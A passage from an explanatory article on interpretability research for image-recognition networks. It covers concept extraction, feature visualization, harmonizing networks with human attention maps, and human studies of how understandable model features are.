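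The framework also scores each concept's importance for each image, so researchers can sort a network's mistakes by the concept behind them. For the class "lemon", the texture of the peel was the top concept in 90% of images. The network mistook an orange for a lemon because of its peel, and a cathedral roof for a lemon because of its wedge shape. When the top concept was a pile of round yellow objects, the network was right only 40% of the time. These per-image explanations seem better suited to the foxes than class-wide rankings, but the evidence for them consists of examples like these, and a utility test would be more convincing.

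### Drawing a concept instead of cropping it

Someone who looks at crops of skiers' legs may label the concept "ski pants" when the network is responding to the sheen of the fabric. Feature visualization gives another way to check that label, because it generates an image that activates the concept. However, on large modern networks, the usual procedure fills the image with fine, meaningless texture.

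Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, introduced a remedy called MACO. Any image is a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its peaks fall). People recognise objects mainly by phase. MACO therefore fixes the magnitudes at their average over natural photographs, so that fine texture can't take over, and adjusts only the phases:

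x = F⁻¹(r·e^(iφ))

F⁻¹ turns the waves back into an image, r is the fixed set of magnitudes, and φ is the set of phases the program adjusts to maximize the chosen unit's response.

The team analysed data from 174 people. Each person saw pairs of images, both copies of the same photograph with a square hiding a different part, and predicted which copy the network would favour. People guided by MACO images had about 2 to 2.5 times the odds of choosing correctly compared with people with no images. The older method, which Chris Olah and colleagues published in 2017, gave no significant benefit.

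All the units in this test were output categories, such as "broccoli" and "peacock", so the result may not carry over to concepts inside the network that have no obvious name. Fel, Boissin and colleagues caution that a realistic image is not necessarily a good explanation. If a network relies on something unnatural, an accurate image of it may have to look unnatural. They recommend MACO as a supplement to other methods, and their website, Lens, shows MACO images alongside crops for the main CRAFT concepts of all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

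### Are extracted concepts easier to recognise than neurons?

All of this work assumes that patterns spread across many neurons make better units of explanation than single neurons do. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* with 481 people, 392 of whom passed the attention and performance checks. The study appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026.

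In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit, nine contrasting images, and two new ones, and picked the new image that belonged with the first nine. The unit was either a neuron or a dictionary element, a pattern extracted by CRAFT. To match the two fairly, the team collected the 300 images that most activated each of 80 neurons per network. For each neuron, they then extracted ten elements from the activity of its layer and kept the one that was most often the strongest. These elements mattered to the networks' decisions at least as much as the neurons did.

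A weakness of the first experiment was that participants could succeed without learning anything about the unit. For example, if the contrasting images all showed monkeys, a participant could simply choose the image without a monkey. In the other two experiments, the team chose contrasting images from the same or related categories.

| Experiment | Neurons | Dictionary elements |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
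| ResNet50, categories matched | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, categories matched | 77.1% | 81.5% |

*Share of correct choices; guessing would give 50%.*

The dictionary elements were easier to recognise than the neurons in every comparison, and they became easier still in deeper layers, while the neurons showed no significant trend. ResNet50 was easier to understand than VGG16, an older network, only when judged by its dictionary elements rather than its neurons. The team suspects that superposition explains this, because ResNet50's elements were spread over more neurons. In the abstract of the journal version, Colin and colleagues say only that the representations are "potentially more superposed".

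A gain of four to nine percentage points is useful but modest, because people could already recognise what most of the neurons responded to. The design may also favour the dictionary slightly, since the team chose one element out of ten but took the neurons as they came. The team acknowledges that matching the categories only partly solved the monkey problem. The bigger limitation is that participants only had to recognise concepts, which a person can do without knowing how the network uses them. They never had to predict a classifier's decision, which is the standard Serre and colleagues set in 2021.

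### Objections to extracted concepts

Concepts can look sensible without being what the model uses. A network may register the grass in a photograph of a St Bernard, and an extraction method may find "grass", even though the network would have given the same answer without it. The importance scores are meant to detect this. On more than 100,000 images, removing concepts in order of their Sobol indices lowered the network's score faster than removing them in the order given by an older, gradient-based measure. On a network with random weights, CRAFT found little but colour, which suggests that the usual concepts come from training.

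These checks leave a gap because CRAFT calculates importance from the reconstructed activity, UWᵀ, not the original. A relative error of 0.57 means that the concepts leave out much of the activity, and CRAFT doesn't score whatever that part contributes to the decision. The husky result is probably the best evidence that the concepts are still relevant, because people who had learned irrelevant concepts could hardly have predicted 94.5% of the classifier's answers.

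Sparse autoencoders are also criticized because their dictionaries vary between training runs. If "rabbit ears" appears in one run but not the next, it is hard to claim that the network contains that concept. *Archetypal SAE* (2025), with Fel as first author, tries to reduce this variation by tying each dictionary entry to a blend of activity patterns from real data. In one example, the method separated a rabbit's ears, body, face and paws more finely than an ordinary sparse autoencoder did. CRAFT can also vary, since non-negative matrix factorization can have more than one solution, although its results changed little between runs.

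Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders had disappointed on practical tasks. A simple linear classifier trained directly on a language model's activity was better at detecting harmful requests. But a linear classifier needs labelled examples, so somebody has to know in advance what to look for, and nobody would have thought to collect pictures of ski pants to explain a shovel classification. The result suggests that concept extraction is more useful for proposing explanations than for monitoring something already known.

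The most far-reaching objection is that a concept may not be a single pattern of activity. In CRAFT and in ordinary sparse autoencoders, a concept can vary only in strength. But a curve also has an orientation, and describing that orientation smoothly through a full turn takes two numbers, such as a sine and a cosine. A method that allows only one number per concept has to split the range of orientations into separate concepts.

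*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), which Serre co-authored, replaces each single pattern with a small block of patterns. Its "block-sparse featurizers" let only a few blocks be active at once, but the values within an active block can vary freely. An ordinary sparse autoencoder had one feature for a rabbit's face, while a block also distinguished the nose from the eyes.

They first tested the method on artificial data whose components they knew. Three versions of it recovered between 93% and 97% of the variation in each component, while a standard sparse autoencoder broke the components into fragments and recovered about 53%. The researchers built the data to have the structure their method assumes, so the test shows that the method can find such structure but not that real networks have it. The evidence that real networks have it comes from DINOv3, a vision foundation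 model. The blocks described its activity more compactly than single patterns could, and its concepts typically had two to four dimensions. In an older network, InceptionV1, neurons known for detecting curves drew on one continuous structure.

In an interview with Lang in *A Beautiful Puzzle* (2026), Fel calls a neural network a glass box rather than a black one: "We can see it, we just don't know what it means yet." Fel says there are hundreds of dictionary-learning methods, and the more important question is what each one assumes. If concepts have several dimensions, the dictionaries in the neuron study may have split some of them. But a person would then have to understand both what a concept is and how it varies, and a more compact description of the network's activity won't necessarily make that easier.

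## Does alignment with human vision make models more robust and easier to understand?

Heatmaps and concept extraction are meant to make a network easier to understand without changing it. Serre also wants to change the network. In an email interview with The American Bazaar, Serre describes a "dream" of AI systems that match human performance "by leveraging human-like visual strategies". Serre says people would have more reason to trust such systems because better-aligned strategies will be easier to interpret. In the 2025 MIT talk, Serre said that aligned networks should also be harder to fool.

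In the kit fox example, heatmaps could not show what the network had picked up in an ear. Alignment with human vision is attractive because, if the network relied on the same properties of the ear as a person does, people could identify those properties from their own perception.

### Teaching a network where people look

A ClickMe player sees a photograph and its label, such as "dog", and paints over the parts that seem most useful for recognising the object. Those parts appear on a blank canvas shown to a neural network, the "student", and the player earns more points the sooner the student names the object. The network replaced the human student of an earlier game, Clicktionary, because pairing up players was slow.

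About 12,000 people played the first version, which produced maps for 196,499 ImageNet images. Each pixel's value is the probability that a player painted it. Players mostly chose parts of the face on animals, and wheels or front grilles on vehicles. The parts people paint might differ from the parts they use to recognize an image, so Serre's group ran a separate check. People could classify a briefly shown image from 1% to 4% of its pixels if those were the pixels with the highest values on the map. With pixels chosen at random, or by an algorithm that detects eye-catching regions, they needed at least ten times as many.

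Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, used the maps to train networks. Their "neural harmonizer" adds a penalty to the usual measure of error:

L = L_class + λ₁ Σᵢ ‖z(Pᵢ(g))⁺ − z(Pᵢ(φ))⁺‖ + λ₂ Σθ²

L_class is the ordinary classification error, g is the network's saliency map and φ is the human map. Pᵢ blurs and shrinks a map to one of several sizes, so the two maps must agree in outline as well as in detail. z rescales each map to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, and the plus sign removes negative values, leaving only the regions of above-average importance. λ₁ sets the weight of the penalty, and the last term discourages large network weights θ.

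Suppose a photograph has four regions: muzzle, ear, cushion and wall. The human map is (4, 0, 0, 0), but the network relies on the cushion, so its map is (0, 0, 4, 0). Rescaling turns each 4 into 1.73 and makes the zeros negative, so they are set back to zero. The penalty at this size is √(1.73² + 1.73²), or about 2.45. If training makes the network rely only on the muzzle, the penalty falls to zero, even if the network's value there is 40 instead of 4.

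Before harmonizing any networks, Fel and colleagues compared 84 existing ones with the human maps, counting the typical agreement between groups of people as 100%. DenseNet121 scored highest, at 38%. The most accurate network, a ConvNeXt that classified 85.8% of ImageNet images correctly, scored 22%. Half of the networks scored no higher than a single average of all the ClickMe maps, which is roughly a blob in the middle of the picture.

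They then harmonized four networks. A vision transformer's alignment rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its accuracy improved by 4%. VGG16 and ResNet50 also improved on both measures, while EfficientNetB0 became much better aligned but hardly more accurate.

The rise in alignment is not very surprising, since the training rewarded it. In a more informative second experiment, the team gave 199 people 550 milliseconds to decide whether a partly hidden image showed an animal. As more of the important pixels became visible, the harmonized transformer's accuracy rose almost exactly as people's did, while the original transformer used those pixels less efficiently. The penalty concerns only where the evidence lies, so it did not require this match.

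### Accuracy no longer brings networks closer to human vision

Engineers might not need ClickMe if networks became more human-like as they improved. Networks once did, but Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) report in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* that the trend has since reversed on three benchmarks.

Brain-Score, a public leaderboard, measures how well a network's activity predicts the responses of neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a part of the primate brain that helps recognise objects. Predictions improved until networks reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, when they explained around half of the variation in the neurons' responses, but more accurate networks have predicted those responses less well. The same reversal appears in recordings of how monkeys' neurons respond to different parts of an image. EVA-02, a network from 2023 that classifies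 images more accurately than people, was no better aligned with the neurons than MobileNetV3 from 2019. Agreement with the ClickMe maps also peaked and then fell.

Harmonized networks predict the activity of the monkey neurons better than their ordinary versions, although they were never trained on neural data. Serre says this improvement is smaller than the one in agreement with people. Since harmonization worked on every type of network the group tried, Serre doubts that network design is the main obstacle and suspects the training images and objectives instead. In preliminary work, a small transformer became better aligned after learning to predict the next frame of a video, but the group had tried this with only one network.

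These results suggest that improving models' accuracy will not by itself give them human-like vision, but they don't show that such vision is worth having. Linsley and colleagues acknowledge that inhuman strategies may be valuable in biomedical image analysis. A network that could really detect a KRAS mutation on a slide would have to use evidence that pathologists cannot see, and harmonizing it with their maps might remove that ability.

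### What alignment does for robustness

In *Beyond Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Feng, Linsley and colleagues measured the smallest change to an image that would alter a network's answer. A network is more tolerant of attacks if this change has to be larger. They also measured how much the change overlapped with the pixels that people find informative. More accurate networks tolerated larger changes, but the changes overlapped less with those pixels.

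That trend counts against a simple link between alignment and robustness, because robustness rose while alignment fell. The better evidence for Serre's claim comes from changing how networks are trained. Harmonization raised both tolerance and alignment, and so did adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images. Only the harmonized networks kept their ImageNet accuracy, but Serre says they did not become as robust as the adversarially trained ones.

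An independent study, *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025), found only a weak correlation between robustness and average human alignment. Some individual alignment benchmarks predicted robustness strongly, however, so the kind of alignment seems to matter.

Serre also hopes that people will notice attacks on an aligned network. An attack's overlap with a ClickMe map is only indirect evidence for this, because a change can fall on a dog's muzzle and still be too faint to see.

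### Can people find an aligned model's features?

Researchers took longer to directly test whether alignment makes models easier to understand than whether it makes them more robust. In April 2026, Colin and colleagues compared DINOv2, its successor DINOv3, and a copy of DINOv2 that other researchers had fine-tuned on NIGHTS, a collection of human judgements about which of two pictures looks more like a third.

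Participants studied one feature at a time, extracted with a sparse autoencoder. They saw an artificial image that strongly excited the feature, nine photographs that did the same, and a heatmap for each photograph. They then clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new photograph. The score s compares the click with a heatmap of that photograph:

s = 0.5 · p / p_μ, if p < p_μ

s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − p_μ) / (1 − p_μ), otherwise

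Here p is the share of pixels no hotter than the one clicked, and p_μ is the same share for a pixel of average heat. Clicking a pixel of average heat scores 0.5, which the team treats as chance, and clicking the hottest pixel scores 1. If p_μ is 0.70 and the participant clicks a pixel with p = 0.85, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15 / 0.30 = 0.75. The team adjusts scores this way to make features comparable when some respond to a small spot and others to half the picture.

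| Model | Median score | Agreement with NIGHTS | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 71.2 | 86.8 | 84 |
| DINOv3 | 78.1 | 87.8 | 83.9 |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned on NIGHTS | 86.8 | 95.5 | 77 |

*All figures are percentages; the scores come from 119 participants.*

People understood the fine-tuned model's features significantly better than those of DINOv2 or DINOv3, which did not differ significantly from each other. This is the most direct support for the claim that alignment helps people understand a model, but the fine-tuning lowered accuracy by seven points. The experiment also did not include a copy of DINOv2 fine-tuned on something other than human judgements, so the extra training itself may have made the features clearer.

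### Six models compared

In May the group (Colin and colleagues) compared six vision transformers, analysing about 13,400 responses from 377 people. Two of the models, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, were trained on labelled images. The other four were foundation models about the size of ViT-B: DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP.

The team had first checked an older test, in which people choose which of two new images activates a feature. They replaced the images meant to illustrate the feature with nearly uninformative ones. Accuracy should have fallen to 50%, but participants still scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on another transformer, ViT-B/32, presumably by elimination. An earlier study had ranked ResNet-50 above ViT-B/32, by 83% to 80%, but subtracting the scores people got with uninformative images puts ViT-B/32 ahead.

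The new study therefore used the clicking task, now called localizability, and added a test of semanticity, in which participants described a feature in a short sentence. CLIP scored the plausibility of each description by how well it matched image crops from where the feature responded most strongly. The chance score was 0.19. A language model scored agreement by how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were. Participants also rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

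| Model | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (supervised) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B (supervised) | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models fell below ViT-B on localizability, plausibility and agreement. DINOv2 inspired the most confidence but had the lowest localizability and agreement, so people's sense that they understand a model is a poor guide to whether they do.

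The team then looked for properties that were associated with localizability. One was locality, which they measured on each feature's heatmap as (√n − ‖x‖₁/‖x‖₂) / (√n − 1), where n is the number of pixels, ‖x‖₁ is the sum of their values and ‖x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. In a map of four pixels, locality is 1 if a single pixel has all the heat, about 0.59 if two share it equally, and 0 if all four do.

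| Property of the model | Correlation with localizability | p |
|---|---|---|
| Locality | 0.91 | 0.011 |
| Coarse-grained similarity alignment (THINGS) | 0.84 | 0.036 |
| Coarse-grained similarity alignment (Levels) | 0.71 | 0.110 |
| Fine-grained similarity alignment (Levels) | 0.20 | 0.705 |
| Strategy alignment | 0.14 | 0.798 |
| Fine-grained similarity alignment (NIGHTS) | −0.41 | 0.418 |
| ImageNet accuracy | −0.48 | 0.333 |
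| Accuracy at outlining objects | −0.54 | 0.273 |

*THINGS, Levels and NIGHTS are collections of human similarity judgements.*

The result for strategy alignment raises doubts about Serre's original claim, because ClickMe measures this kind of alignment and harmonization increases it. Colin and colleagues suggest that a model can attend to the same regions as people and still encode them in a way nobody can understand. But neither the April nor the May experiment included a harmonized model. Comparing a transformer with and without harmonization would test the claim much more directly.

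The team concludes that interpretability is unrelated to performance, but the correlations are around −0.5, so there may be a real trade-off that six models are too few to confirm. The coarse-grained result is also fragile. The paper labels its figures as rank correlations, but *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, a shorter account of the clicking experiment by Colin, Oliver and Serre, labels the 0.84 as an ordinary correlation. The second label fits the published scores, which give a rank correlation of 0.77, and that is not significant with six models.

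Another difficulty is that the team used heatmaps from one method, RISE, both to score the clicks and to measure locality. When they rescored the clicks with a different attribution method, HSIC, ViT-B stayed on top and the order was broadly similar (a rank correlation of 0.71, p = 0.11). But ViT-B's lead over the best foundation model shrank from 6.3 points to 1.4, and DINOv3 and CLIP overtook ViT-S. That weakens the evidence for a large gap between supervised and foundation models. Locality correlated at 0.99 with the plausibility of people's descriptions, which gives the link with locality some support that doesn't depend on scoring clicks.

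The 2021 utility study's method would have required a control group that clicked without seeing the explanations, but neither paper reports one. Someone who always clicked the main object would do well on a model whose features are concentrated on that object, even without understanding any of them. Naming the main object could also earn a decent plausibility score.

### Why did fine-grained tuning help?

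NIGHTS is a dataset of human judgments about fine-grained image similarity. In the April results, fine-tuning DINOv2 on NIGHTS made the model much easier to understand, but in the May results, agreement with NIGHTS predicted nothing.

Part of the answer is probably that the May models differed little in their agreement with NIGHTS. Their scores ran only from 83.5% to 87.8%, according to Colin and colleagues, while the fine-tuned model reached 95.5%. Comparing the May models with each other can't show what a much larger increase would do.

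Locality may explain the rest. In April, Colin and colleagues observed that the fine-tuned model's features were more confined to small regions and relied less on context. Fine-tuning on NIGHTS could therefore have helped people understand the features by making them more local, while existing models that differ slightly in fine-grained alignment may not differ in locality. This is an inference, because the April observation came from looking at examples and nobody has varied locality on its own. If it is right, human judgements may be only one way to get understandable features, and an objective that rewards locality directly might also work. DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, scored higher than DINOv2 in both experiments, which is consistent with this explanation but does not establish it.

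### Similarity alignment outside Serre's group

Sundaram, Fu and colleagues had already fine-tuned several models on the similarity judgements in NIGHTS for *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?* (2024). The fine-tuned models counted objects better in 35 of 36 comparisons and were better at finding a given garment among shop photographs, but they did not improve at standard image classification. The loss of accuracy in April is consistent with this.

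Unlike the April experiment, their study also had a control for the effect of extra training. Fine-tuning on triplets built from ImageNet's category labels instead of human judgements made little difference to counting or retrieval, so the gains did not come from extra training alone. Fine-tuning on THINGS, whose judgements are coarse-grained, made performance worse. Sundaram and colleagues call NIGHTS "mid-level" rather than fine-grained because its pictures share a subject but vary in pose, layout, colour and number of objects.

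Aligning models with THINGS damaged interpretability, but the effect of coarse-grained alignment seems to depend on the method. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024, published in *Nature* in 2025), Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues also started with the THINGS judgements. They fitted a "teacher" model to THINGS, used it to generate human-like judgements about a much wider range of ImageNet images, and trained other models to imitate those judgements. Before this training, called AligNet, one ordinary transformer placed lizards near plants and fruit with similar textures or backgrounds. Afterwards, it placed them near other animals.

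AligNet raised the models' agreement with people on coarse-grained comparisons from 36–57% to 66–69%. It improved accuracy at classifying images from a single labelled example per category in 32 of 40 cases. It also raised accuracy by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that models tend to misclassify. This last result supports a link between alignment and robustness to difficult photographs rather than to deliberate attacks.

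Muttenthaler and colleagues hope that such models will also be more interpretable, but they did not test this on people. Their models would suit the clicking task well, because AligNet changes coarse-grained alignment by far more than the six models in May differed from one another. If people found the features easier to locate even though the features were no more local, coarse-grained alignment would probably matter in its own right.
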